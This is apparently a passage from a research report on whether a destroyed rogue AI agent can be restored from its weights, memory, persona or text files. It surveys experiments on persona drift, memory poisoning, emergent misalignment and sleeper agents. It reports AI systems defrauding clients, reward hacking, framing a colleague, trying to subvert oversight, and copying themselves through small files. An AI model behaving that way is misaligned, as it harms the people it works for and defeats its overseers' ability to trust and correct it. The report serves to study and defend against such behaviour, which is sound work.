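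Under the persona account, whether Pedlar can be restored depends on how distinctive it was. If its manner and values were the model's default assistant character, they return whenever anyone runs the weights, but they were never unique to Pedlar. If they came mainly from its instructions and notes, the raid destroyed their source. Even then, a successful imitation based on its old messages would count as Pedlar on this account, even if it knew none of Pedlar's clients.

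Names and self-descriptions are poor evidence of any of this. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) separates three layers of an agent's identity. The implementation layer includes things like memory slots and tool permissions, the functional layer is the goals and plans that constrain behaviour, and the narrative layer is what the agent says about itself, such as "I am FinanceBot". The stranger could recreate Pedlar's narrative layer just by writing "You are Pedlar" in a new agent's instructions, but that agent would have none of Pedlar's plans.

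### The agent as a handful of text files

The text-file account grew out of concern about OpenClaw agents in early 2026. People worried about this danger call it a "personality self-replicator". The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, the scaffold is public, and the model can be a commercial one that the agent pays to use. Such an agent could therefore spread without copying any weights or being capable enough to run its own model. The people who worry about this expect it to be possible well before a model can steal and run its own weights.

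Zhao's design and the text-file account both place the agent outside the model, but they have different tests for whether a copy is the same agent. The text-file account requires neither an approved successor nor a complete memory. Each copy can edit its own files, so copies may diverge, and those that spread best become more common. Copies can also combine parts of each other's files. As with versions of a chain letter, there may be no sharp line between one such agent and another.

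Participants in an online discussion of the idea disagreed about the name. One critic said that "personality" was too close to "persona", which usually means a character produced by a prompt and weights together. He preferred to call an OpenClaw agent a scaffolded system, made up of code, memory, prompts and persona. The proponent replied that a scaffolded system includes the model, and that people kept missing that neither the model nor most of the scaffold had to be copied. Another participant wanted to distinguish what prompts contribute to a character from what training contributes, because a model like Claude has a fairly limited range of characters whatever its instructions.

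That last comment exposes the account's main weakness, which is that an agent's behaviour depends on more than its files, even if they may be all that has to be copied. One OpenClaw user, who ran an agent for research, found it passive and inclined to ask permission before acting. He thought an agent set up for harm on the same commercial model would fail because the model, though capable enough, was not inclined to cause harm. He expected the danger to grow once open models became as capable, since people can retrain those to remove their safeguards.

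Pedlar's files would therefore be more dangerous with a model more willing to act on them. On the text-file account, the raid ended Pedlar if no copy of those files survived, whether or not the weights are available. Public weights would make a restart harder to prevent if a copy turned up, because no company could block it by refusing to serve the model.

### Two copies

Suppose two people each find the March backup and start it on the same checkpoint at the same moment. *Can you be selfish without a self?* cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between qualitative identity, which means being alike, and numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing. The two agents start out qualitatively but not numerically identical, and they stop being alike as soon as different clients write to them.

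Suppose someone starts two copies, A and B, from the saved weights of a destroyed agent called Pedlar. They cannot both be the original Pedlar. If they were, A and B would be the same agent, but someone could shut A down while B kept working, so they are different agents. At least one of them is therefore not Pedlar, and nothing about the copies shows which.

Parfit made this argument about people in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a surgeon dividing a man's brain and transplanting the halves into two bodies, so that both patients woke with the man's memories and character. If only one transplant had succeeded, it would seem natural to say that the man had survived. But he cannot be both patients, and there is no reason to say he is one rather than the other. Yet it would be odd to call the outcome as bad as death, since both transplants succeeded. Parfit concluded that what matters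 in survival is psychological continuity rather than identity. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and traits with the right kind of cause, and one person can have that relation to two later people.

The potential for harm likewise doesn't depend on whether either copy is numerically identical to Pedlar. Both copies would know the same gullible clients and could send them two sets of false invoices, so a defender would be wrong to close the case on the ground that neither copy is Pedlar. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* avoids the problem of having two copies by having a custodian choose one successor, which works only if the other copy can be kept from acting. In *New in Draft*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raises a related difficulty for ethics. Individual rights presuppose stable, countable persons, he notes, and beings able to divide and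 merge at will would not fit that assumption.

If a stranger starts a fresh agent from the surviving weights, that agent lacks nearly all of the continuity that matters in Parfit's terms, so it is more like a twin of the destroyed agent, raised elsewhere, than the same agent restored.

### The boundary an agent's instructions draw

An agent's instructions may define what counts as the agent. *The Artificial Self*, a 2026 paper by Douglas, Kulveit and others, examines several possible boundaries for the agent, including the instance, the weights, the persona, the lineage of successive model versions and the scaffolded system. *Persona self-replication experiment* links these boundaries to computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself and gain resources. A system that identified with its weights might try to prevent the model's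 retirement or copy the weights elsewhere. One that identified with its whole scaffolded system might seek more tools or a smarter model, and one that identified with a single conversation might try to keep the user talking.

*The Artificial Self* reports a test of how readily models accept a given boundary for the self. Thirteen models from six companies received either instructions that placed the self at one of six boundaries or a minimal instruction that gave only a name and the role of AI assistant. The experimenters told each model that its identity might be switched and had it rate all seven descriptions, under neutral labels, from 1 to 5. Models given one of the six boundaries made their own description the top choice in 75 to 96 per cent of trials, while models given the minimal instruction preferred to switch in 84 per cent. With the minimal instruction, 11 of the 13 models rated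 the persona highest.

A related test with 15 models checked whether the wording was responsible. On a scale from −2 to +2, a description that placed the self in the weights averaged 0.59, and a complete rewrite with the same meaning averaged 0.58. A version with added contradictions averaged −1.72. The models evidently responded to what the descriptions meant.

These ratings are weak evidence of what an agent would do to protect itself, because they come from a single exchange and companies train models in how to talk about themselves. They suggest, though, that a page of instructions can largely determine which boundary a model endorses. Pedlar's instructions would disappear with its files, and a fresh agent with bare instructions would probably lean towards the model's usual character. The instructions could also give investigators a lead, if they read them before erasing the disks. An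 agent told that it consists of its files has more reason to hide a copy of them than a copy of weights that anyone can download.

### What a defender needs to know

The table compares four possible restarts. The last column gives the harm a defender should expect.

| What someone starts | Is it Pedlar if the agent is its weights? | Its durable state? | Its persona? | Its text files? | Harm that could return |
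|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public weights alone | Yes | No | Only if Pedlar had the model's default character | No | General skill, and any tendency to deceive that training produced |
| The March backup on the same weights | Yes | An unauthorised copy | Yes | Yes | The same, plus the victims, plans and habits recorded by March |
| The March backup on another model | No | An unauthorised copy | Depends on how well the model plays the part | Yes | The recorded victims and plans, with the new model's skill and willingness |
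| New instructions imitating Pedlar, on the same weights | Yes | No | Yes, if the imitation is good | No | General skill and trained tendencies, plus the chance to fool former clients |

The accounts disagree in every row about whether Pedlar is back, but the last column can be filled in from the surviving parts alone. For predicting harm, then, the dispute over identity is mostly about wording.

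The accounts are more useful for deciding where to look, and they lead to different searches. Someone who equates the agent with its weights will try to restrict the model and will suspect every agent that runs on it. That makes sense for weights stolen from one company, but for a public checkpoint it is hopeless and would cast suspicion on thousands of harmless agents. Investigators who accept the durable-state account will look for backups and credentials, and might close the case while a model with a trained tendency to deceive was still in circulation. Those who accept the persona account will watch for imitations, including models trained on Pedlar's old messages. Those who accept the text-file account will search for very small files and ask the companies that sell access to models to cut the agent off, although the second measure would not have stopped Pedlar, which ran on a public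 model.

On all four accounts, stopping the running processes is not enough, and investigators have reason to fear a surviving backup running on the original checkpoint, even if it would not count as Pedlar on the durable-state account. None of the accounts implies that the weights will bring back the wallet key or the clients' trust.

Whether a restarted system counts as the same agent matters when somebody has to answer for what an agent did. Beckmann and Butlin observe that people hold individuals responsible for their own actions, not for other people's, and that we may want to extend this practice to AI. Suppose a stranger starts an agent from the surviving weights and it cheats a customer. The case file on the destroyed agent won't show who started the new one or where its money went, so investigators would have to begin with the stranger.

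## Experiments that change one part of an agent and keep the rest

The most direct test of restoration would be to take an agent that had run for months, delete everything except its weights, run the weights again, and compare the new agent with the old one. Nobody appears to have published that test on a rogue agent, but in 2026 several researchers removed or replaced one part of a harmless agent and measured what changed.

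Fixed weights compute their output from the context, so changing the context will change the agent's behaviour somehow. The experiments give a rough idea of how much it changes and in what ways.

### The agent that stopped being Paul

Paul, the personal agent with 44,654 characters of standing instructions, ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user on Discord, a chat service. Between conversations, its software sent it scheduled "heartbeat" messages prompting it to check whether anything needed attention. In February 2026, after a series of heartbeats, the user sent an ordinary greeting. The agent referred to Paul as somebody else and claimed it could not message the user on Discord. After the user pointed out that they were reading its words on Discord, its next reply sounded like Paul again.

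Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repeated heartbeats had gradually displaced Paul's persona. He recovered the session from a backup and ran 46 tests on the same version of the model, including an exact replay of the incident. The persona stayed in the instructions throughout, and none of the tests failed.

The cause was a fault in the scaffold. When a session started, the software put Paul's persona into the system prompt, the standing instructions that models learn in training to prioritize. When the session resumed, the software left the persona out. From the second turn on, the model therefore had the harness's general instructions and the whole conversation so far, but not the instruction to be Paul.

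Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault in an experiment. In 40 sessions he supplied the persona only on the first turn, as the faulty software had done, and in 20 he supplied it on every turn. Each session ran for 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats before a person wrote to the agent. He counted three kinds of failure: the agent sent the person a heartbeat acknowledgement, did not recognise that the person was talking to it, or treated Paul as somebody else.

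| Heartbeats before the person wrote | Any failure, persona missing | Treated Paul as somebody else, persona missing | Any failure, persona present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| 7 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Total | 37 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 0 of 20 |

The failure rate was 92.5 per cent without the persona (95 per cent confidence interval about 80 to 97 per cent) and zero with it (0 to 16 per cent). The effect is very large even if the true rates lie at the closest ends of these intervals. More heartbeats did not make failure more likely.

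Putting the persona back reversed the effect, with the same weights throughout. When Fraile Navarro restored it on the turn when the person wrote, the agent answered normally in 10 of 10 sessions. It did so in another 10 of 10 when he also deleted a line telling the agent that it was on Discord. In five more sessions, he removed and then restored the persona within one conversation, and each time the agent went from treating Paul as a third party to speaking as Paul.

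A conversation could also sustain the persona without the instructions. In 20 sessions, Fraile Navarro replaced the heartbeats with a conversation between Paul and a person that was full of Paul's character, and then dropped the persona from the instructions. None of the 20 agents treated Paul as somebody else. The comparison changed both who was writing to the agent and how much of Paul's character the messages contained, so it cannot show which mattered. The sessions were also short, and nobody knows how long a conversation alone could sustain the persona.

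A recovered transcript might therefore bring back some of an agent's manner even if its instruction files were gone. A long, chatty exchange between Pedlar and a client could be enough to produce something that sounded like Pedlar for a few turns. A log of automatic server checks would probably be much less useful.

### Agents that sounded normal

The objection that had seemed to correct the problem in the original incident was unreliable. When Fraile Navarro sent it to the 37 agents that had failed, only 13 went back to ordinary conversation. Others treated it as part of someone else's conversation with Paul.

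Even the agents that recovered mostly did not go back to being Paul. In a larger follow-up, only 1 of 18 recovered agents answered as Paul when asked "who am I talking to right now?", compared with 17 of 17 agents that had kept the persona in their instructions. Most of the recovered agents called themselves Claude, the default character of the underlying model.

He adopted the scoring rule behind these figures after the people and models scoring the replies disagreed. Many replies mentioned both Paul and the underlying model, and the revised rule scored replies by which of them the agent meant by "I". The rule he had fixed in advance gave nearly the same gap, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17. A stricter version, which accepted only replies that named Paul and did not mention the model, gave zero in both groups because even the healthy agents described themselves as Paul running on Opus 4.5.

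Another variation removed the name "Paul" from the person's greeting. None of the 10 agents without the persona then spoke of Paul as somebody else, and their replies looked healthy. But all 10 identified themselves as Claude when Fraile Navarro asked who they were, so the name in the greeting had revealed the change of persona rather than caused it.

Normal-sounding conversation is thus poor evidence that a restarted agent has its old persona. Paul's case also suggests that a fresh agent would have the character Anthropic trained into the model, since these agents reverted to it. Paul's persona files were intact, but they had no effect on turns where the scaffold failed to insert them. Someone restoring an agent from a backup could likewise recover its persona files but fail to insert them, and get a polite default assistant.

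The agents kept their conversation history, so the experiment falls short of a complete wipe. It covers one model, one harness and one fault, and Paul was harmless to begin with. It shows that a persona supplied by instructions can disappear while the weights stay the same. Fraile Navarro did not test whether a harmful goal would disappear with the persona.

### What an identity document adds

Ada's identity document is about 4,200 tokens long and includes sample replies from earlier sessions. *Measuring What Persists* compares Claude Sonnet's answers to seven questions with and without that document. The answers averaged 4.67 out of 5 for resemblance to Ada with the document, and 2.17 points lower without it.

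When asked for a status update on its current research, Ada produced 55 different ten-token openings in 200 answers, while the model without the document began the same way every time. That model had no research to report, so a stock reply was natural.

The study also measured how far apart the two sets of openings were. Let P be the distribution of openings with the document, Q the distribution without it, and M the average of the two. The distance is

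d(P, Q) = √(½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M))

where each sum runs over all the openings. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and about 0.83 if they have no opening in common. Menon proposed judging an agent's continuity by this general method, comparing response probabilities at two times.

The distance depended heavily on the question. It reached the maximum of 0.83 for the status update and for a question about the agent's most uncertain belief, but was 0.42 for a question about whether the agent really cared about its work. Andrew Tanner, who wrote the study and built Ada, infers that the document supplies an answer where training left the model without a settled one. He thinks it only partly displaces the strong answers the model learned in training on subjects such as whether an AI has feelings or an identity.

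Something like this would make sense for Pedlar. Deleting its instructions might greatly change its answers about its business but hardly change its answers on a subject that the publisher had covered thoroughly in training. But one of the distances behind the theory looks wrong. The study gives a distance of 0.28 for a challenge to Ada to prove it had a persistent identity. It also reports that 78 per cent of Ada's answers to that challenge began with "I", while 94 per cent of the bare model's began with "This". Those percentages imply a distance of at least 0.54, so they and the reported distance cannot both be right unless they come from different samples.

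Other reasons for caution are that Tanner did the qualitative scoring himself and that Ada contributed to the research. He also withdrew one finding, that Ada's character faded as the context grew longer. He had lengthened the context by repeating a single block of text, and when he used varied text instead, he found no fading in contexts of up to 150,000 tokens.

Ada's document also failed a test that Paul's had passed. After ten turns of flattery and pressure to agree, Ada's answers were 0.62 away from its normal ones, and inserting the document again did not change that distance. Tanner did not try inserting any other text, so the failure may have had little to do with the document itself. But the result suggests that someone who restored an agent's instructions along with its last conversation might not get its usual character back if that conversation had pushed it strongly the other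 way.

### Drift that any long session can cause

Some of what looks like an agent's individual character may be an ordinary effect of working for a long time. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions of people using AI agents, mostly for programming. They copied the context at several points, added an unrelated question to each copy, and discarded the copy after the agent answered, so the questions could not affect the original session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length.

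A model might say it has no preferences after filler text but name Python as its favourite language after hours of debugging. Of 23 models compared on one session, 17 moved at least 0.30 points away from the usual assistant manner on a scale of 0 to 3. Replacing older messages with a summary, as agent software does when the context fills up, did not reliably undo the change.

Ding and colleagues found a similar shift when they used a shuffled history or one from an unrelated session, so the shift in manner did not depend on the particular events an agent had been through. If Pedlar had become blunter over a year of work, a fresh agent on the same model might also become blunter after a few hours of similar work, without inheriting anything from Pedlar.

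A short reminder of the assistant's role restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested, although placebo reminders suggested that the interruption itself caused part of the effect. Agents that kept their real history also made more accurate tool calls when they continued the same task, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the task information in that history. An agent that loses its context therefore loses this information, and its manner may also change.

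### Exchanging personas and memories

The strongest evidence on memory comes from Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. They simulated a society of 50 agents, all running on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the 122-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier. Each agent had a fixed persona and kept its own memory. The agents had no assigned task and could post publicly, send private messages or join group discussions.

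The experimenters saved copies of the agents and gave some of them another agent's persona or memory. Across 20 pairs, either change moved the recipient's measured behaviour about 60 per cent of the way towards the donor's, and memory had slightly more effect than persona. The two effects add up to more than 100 per cent, which suggests that they overlap. An agent writes its memory in character, so its notes probably repeat much of its persona.

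Alisch and colleagues also restarted an agent inside the running society with another agent's accumulated state. It behaved like the other agent from its next turn on. This is good evidence that a continuation can take up an old agent's behaviour without first relearning it. All the agents shared one set of weights, so the differences between them had to come from something other than the weights.

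Their main experiment also wiped the agents' memories repeatedly, by starting the same society ten times from the same initial conditions. Each run began with the original personas and no memories of earlier runs. In every run, the agents first talked with many others and then settled into a few lasting pairs. Some pairs formed in several runs, more often than chance or the agents' general sociability would predict.

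So an agent with its instructions but not its memory may rebuild some of its old relationships. But when the experimenters changed the personas or the model, the same pairs no longer recurred more often than chance, by the stricter of their two estimates. Each agent also met the same 49 others every time, and their memories had been reset too. Pedlar's former clients, by contrast, would remember the fraud, and the stranger running the public weights would not have Pedlar's instructions.

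### Thirteen agents on a live network

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, compared instructions, memory and model by running 13 OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents. Each agent had about 400 sessions. One was a control with the default settings, four had different personality files, four had different models, and four had different rules about memory and how freely to act.

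The average length of the agents' posts and comments is a rough measure of each part's effect. Every row includes the control, which averaged 91.9 words.

| What differed | Shortest average | Longest average | Longest divided by shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality file | 9.3 words | 261.5 words | 28 |
| Model | 91.9 words | 215.9 words | 2.3 |
| Rules and memory | 66.2 words | 93.2 words | 1.4 |

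The measure is biased toward the personality file, which seems to have by far the largest effect. The agent with the shortest messages had instructions to speak rarely and to prefer one precise sentence to a paragraph, while the one with the longest was told to explain every idea fully, so the table mostly shows that agents follow instructions about length. Similarly, an agent told to challenge popular opinions used 32.7 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, compared with the control's 10.8.

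Changing the model also changed behavior in ways no one had requested. With the same default personality file, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote more than twice as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT 5.4 asked no questions and stayed in one of the site's communities, while Gemini took part in eight. Some habits evidently come with the weights. However, the agents whose model was changed also received a slightly different prompt from the control at each session, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

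The experimenters erased two of the agents' memory files each session and told them to treat every session as new, which is close to the wipe considered here. Losing memory had no consistent effect. Among the agents free to act on their own judgement, the one without memory wrote less (66.2 words versus 89.0) and visited fewer communities (five versus eight). Among the agents under cautious rules, the one without memory wrote more (93.2 words versus 84.5) and visited more communities (11 versus four).

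Wilson and colleagues suggest that the forgetful cautious agent explored more because it had formed no attachment to particular communities. The other pair of agents showed the opposite pattern, so chance is at least as good an explanation. With only one agent for each setting, the differences between settings can't be compared with the ordinary variation between identical agents, so a standardised effect size can't be calculated. The wipe may also have been incomplete, because OpenClaw kept one session running between scheduled checks and earlier exchanges may have stayed in the context after the files were deleted.

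### Removing a poisoned note

In the self-published paper *Selective Revocation and Replay*, Uyar tested whether an agent stops misbehaving when someone removes the bad part of its memory. Such misbehaviour is closer to what a defender worries about most than message length or personality is.

The agent ran on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and could search and read a set of local documents. In one scenario, it read a travel guide containing a malicious instruction to consult a restricted file about reimbursements. The agent stored that instruction in its memory, along with a true fact about a meal allowance. In later sessions, it kept returning to the restricted file because of the stored instruction, even though the travel guide was no longer in its context.

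Uyar's software records which sources each memory came from. Once someone identifies the malicious document, the software withdraws every memory derived from it and rebuilds the affected ones from clean sources. Uyar ran two scenarios three times each, with and without this repair. The attack still worked in all six runs without the repair but failed in all six with it, and the repaired agent gave correct answers and remembered the legitimate facts.

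The weights were identical before and after, so in these runs the misbehaviour depended on the stored text. If Pedlar cheated clients because its notes recorded that cheating had worked, a fresh agent from the public weights would not have that reason to cheat. A partial wipe may not stop the misbehaviour, because a single surviving note kept the agent misbehaving.

A broader comparison covered eight scenarios, using fixed rules in place of a language model. A full memory reset stopped the attack but lost all the useful facts the agent had stored. Uyar found that selective repair retained 75 per cent of them, as did rolling the agent back to an earlier save and replaying later events. Selective repair took fewer additional model calls than the rollback (9 rather than 17) when the agent stored separate memories. It had no advantage when the agent kept a running summary, because the software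 then always had to fall back on the rollback.

The evidence is weak because the six repetitions of two scenarios are not independent cases, and the live model never went through a full reset. Uyar assumed that someone already knew which document was malicious and that the software had recorded where every memory came from. A year of Pedlar's experience would not come from a single malicious document. The method also does not change the weights, so it could not remove a tendency that came from training.

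### Moving a persona into other weights

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* tested keeping an agent's files while changing its model, but the test tasks were simple sums, which revealed little about character. In another 2026 experiment, researchers tried to train the character into the new model's weights. They used an "awakened" persona from Reddit that described itself as becoming something more than a tool. Some users had encountered personas of this type in GPT-4o.

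The experimenters first trained GPT-4o to favour this persona. That model, acting in character, then helped choose what a successor should preserve. The experimenters trained an unaltered copy of GPT-4o on the resulting conversations and called the new model the offspring. They also trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on the same material.

To see whether the weights had changed in the intended direction, the researchers removed the persona's instructions and asked each model to rate seven possible identities from −2 to +2, a method taken from *The Artificial Self*. A model's preference score was its rating of the awakened persona minus its average rating of the other six. GPT-4o scored −1.08 before training, and the offspring scored +1.38. Llama's score barely changed, from +0.25 to +0.42. Each score was the average of only four trials.

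The experimenters also tested whether the original model could tell its own answers from its offspring's. They gave both models the persona's instructions and the same 50 questions, then asked the original which answers were its own. It was right 58 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Chance could easily explain that difference, but with 50 questions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 71 per cent. The offspring may have been a very close copy, or the test may have been too small to detect the differences.

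When the original had to tell its own answers from those of plain GPT-4o, which had the persona's instructions but no special training, it was right only 22 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the original could evidently detect a difference, but it chose the plain model's answers as its own in 39 cases out of 50.

The wording of the test probably caused this. An earlier version had led the original to prefer exaggerated performances of the persona, so the experimenters added a warning not to be fooled by them. The original then judged the plain model's version more genuine. The experimenters thought another change of wording could easily reverse the result. The 22 per cent therefore doesn't show that the plain model was a better copy than the offspring, and the 58 per cent may also depend on the wording.

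The offspring's recognisable manner still came mainly from the instructions in its prompt. When the offspring answered without them, the original told the two apart in 49 cases out of 50. Training had nevertheless given the offspring's weights a preference for the persona. An altered checkpoint of a wiped agent could therefore retain a leaning towards the old persona even when little of it showed in ordinary answers.

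### From self-description to goals

A preference score measures what a model writes when someone asks it to rate identities. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* reports that models can prefer to keep a self-contradictory identity given in their instructions even when offered a coherent one. The pattern was weaker but still present in newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. A high rating for an identity is therefore weak evidence that the model has a stable aim connected with that identity.

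The same gap affects the tests of Paul and Ada. An agent could call itself Claude and still work through Paul's task list, or call itself Paul after forgetting every task. To find out whether a goal had survived a wipe, an experimenter would have to give the agent tools and opportunities to pursue it and watch what it did over many steps. Uyar's experiment comes closest because it counted visits to a restricted file, but its tasks were short and the bad instruction came from a planted document.

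None of the agents began with a harmful goal of its own. When Paul lost its persona, it reverted to a default character that Anthropic had trained to be helpful and harmless, so the loss mainly inconvenienced its user. A model with a trained tendency to deceive could revert to deception instead.

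## Whether harmful goals are stored in the weights

How dangerous a new agent would be depends largely on why the old one did harm. If training gave Pedlar's model a tendency to cheat people when money runs short, the stranger's new agent has that tendency too and may show it the first time it cannot pay for its server. If Pedlar cheated because of its instructions or notes, the raid removed the cause, and the public weights might be no more dangerous than any other equally capable model.

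A harmful goal also combines an aim with a willingness to hurt people to achieve it. Pedlar's aim was to keep its servers paid for, which was harmless in itself and came from its instructions and situation. Pedlar was dangerous because it would send a false invoice to get the money. The aim disappears with the files, but anyone who starts a new agent will give it another aim, so any willingness to hurt people that remains in the weights matters more than the lost aim.

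A model has a harmful disposition in its weights if it is likely to respond harmfully in many contexts, including some that give it no special reason to. Experimenters cannot read a list of goals from a checkpoint, so they look for such a disposition by training the same model in different ways and testing every version with the same prompts. To measure the effect of context, they keep the weights fixed and change the situation.

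### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of examples. In each example, an assistant answered a request for Python code with insecure code and did not mention the flaw. When then asked about other things, such as how to make a quick buck, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, although the examples contained nothing of the kind. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) reported in *Conditional misalignment* that 20 per cent of answers were misaligned, rising to 65 per cent when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

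Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison datasets. One had secure code in reply to the same requests. The other had the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests. Since the insecure code was the same, the difference must have come from the requests. The researchers' explanation was that hiding a security flaw in code implies malice unless the user asked for the flaw for a legitimate reason, and that the model learns the implied character along with the code.

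Later experiments found the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, all of which have open weights, according to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports each produced it. A single rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind, was enough. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, a rank-1 adapter contains 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes at two bytes each. Paul's persona text was about the same size, so investigators could overlook a harmful adapter on a disk as easily as a few pages of instructions. A misaligned model may also still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so a test that only counts refusals can miss the problem.

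Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained Qwen and Phi models on several narrow datasets and found that misalignment usually grew as a model learned its data better. Training on the most downvoted answers from a chemistry question-and-answer site caused broad misalignment, but training on the most popular answers also caused some. Some of what looks like newly learned malice may therefore be the loss of earlier safety training, which harmless further training can erode.

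Pedlar ran on the unaltered public checkpoint, so its weights could contain a harmful disposition only if something had gone wrong in the publisher's training. These results would matter a good deal if Pedlar had trained on its own logs. After a year of successful deception, it might have become dishonest about much more than invoices, and even honest logs might have weakened the publisher's safeguards.

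### Cheating learned in ordinary training

Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model automatically when its work passes a check. For programming, the check is usually a set of tests, and a model may find a way to pass them without solving the problem, for example by ending the program before the tests run. Researchers call this reward hacking. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours points out in *Landmark new METR report* (2026) that training reinforces reward hacking each time it succeeds.

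In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about several ways to cheat, either in its prompt or through invented documents, and trained it on Anthropic's production coding tasks where those cheats worked. *Shallow Beliefs*, by Jose and Stastny (2026) of Redwood Research, summarizes the results: models that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious users, tried to subvert oversight and reasoned about harmful goals. The experiment is closer to a publisher's normal work than the insecure-code experiment because the reward came from ordinary coding tests, but the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat.

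MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the misaligned models conventional safety training on chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but that up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. A fresh agent works through tools, so the agent tests better indicate what it might do.

Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on Claude, because Anthropic has not published its weights. Three researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tried it on four open models instead. In Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the models learned to cheat fairly reliably but became misaligned only sometimes. The table gives some of their worst cases. In the "framing a colleague" test, the model works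 as a trading assistant and can invent a rule violation by a human manager, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role.

| Model | How it learned about the cheats | Misaligned, average of six tests | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% |
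| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 5.7% | 15% |

In the worst run, framing a colleague accounts for nearly 11 of the 12.8 points, so that model misbehaved mostly in one specific way. The two Olmo 7B runs with documents differed only in their random starting conditions, yet one framed the colleague much more often than the other. The largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, showed little increase in misalignment when its prompt described the cheats.

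Another team trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 (the model that Ash and Quinn run on) on a wider range of coding tasks and let them find the cheats themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and it learned to replace a system program with one that always reported success. Neither model became more misaligned on Anthropic's six tests. Both did become broadly misaligned when the team fine-tuned them on bad examples, as Betley and colleagues had done. The team's best guess is that the varied tasks taught the models a collection of tricks rather than a malicious character.

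Jose and Stastny reproduced Anthropic's result. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and the model became misaligned as it learned to cheat. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this exercise, the model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never cheated. This technique, called inoculation prompting, reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in Anthropic's study, though Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in theirs. The same cheating can apparently leave different dispositions in the weights, depending on how the training prompt presents it.

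Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model before it learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model then described reward hacking favorably, even when someone argued against it. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs. Only 1 of the 126 ways to divide the nine runs into groups of four and five gives a difference this large, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

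Asking the surviving model about its values would therefore be a poor test of a fresh agent. Jose and Stastny's model expressed approval of reward hacking more often than the original model in every kind of test, but those answers did not predict how it would behave after further training. Self-reports still carry some information, since one study that Dubiński and colleagues cite found that emergently misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful.

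### Dispositions that need a trigger

Some harmful dispositions stay hidden until something in the context brings them out. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to act maliciously when a chosen trigger appeared, then tried to remove the behaviour. Under some conditions it survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them.

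Dubiński and colleagues found that triggers can also arise by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 per cent were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of general questions, and its answers to a user who complained of being bored on a road trip, for instance, were all acceptable. But 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

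Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations produced a larger effect. Even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. When the model was asked to format its answers as a Python string, which resembled the code examples, the rate was 25 per cent.

Later training on good examples reduced the misalignment but did not remove it. Dubiński and colleagues trained models that had become misaligned from insecure code on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the prompt requested a Python string, 0.41 per cent of their answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without that request.

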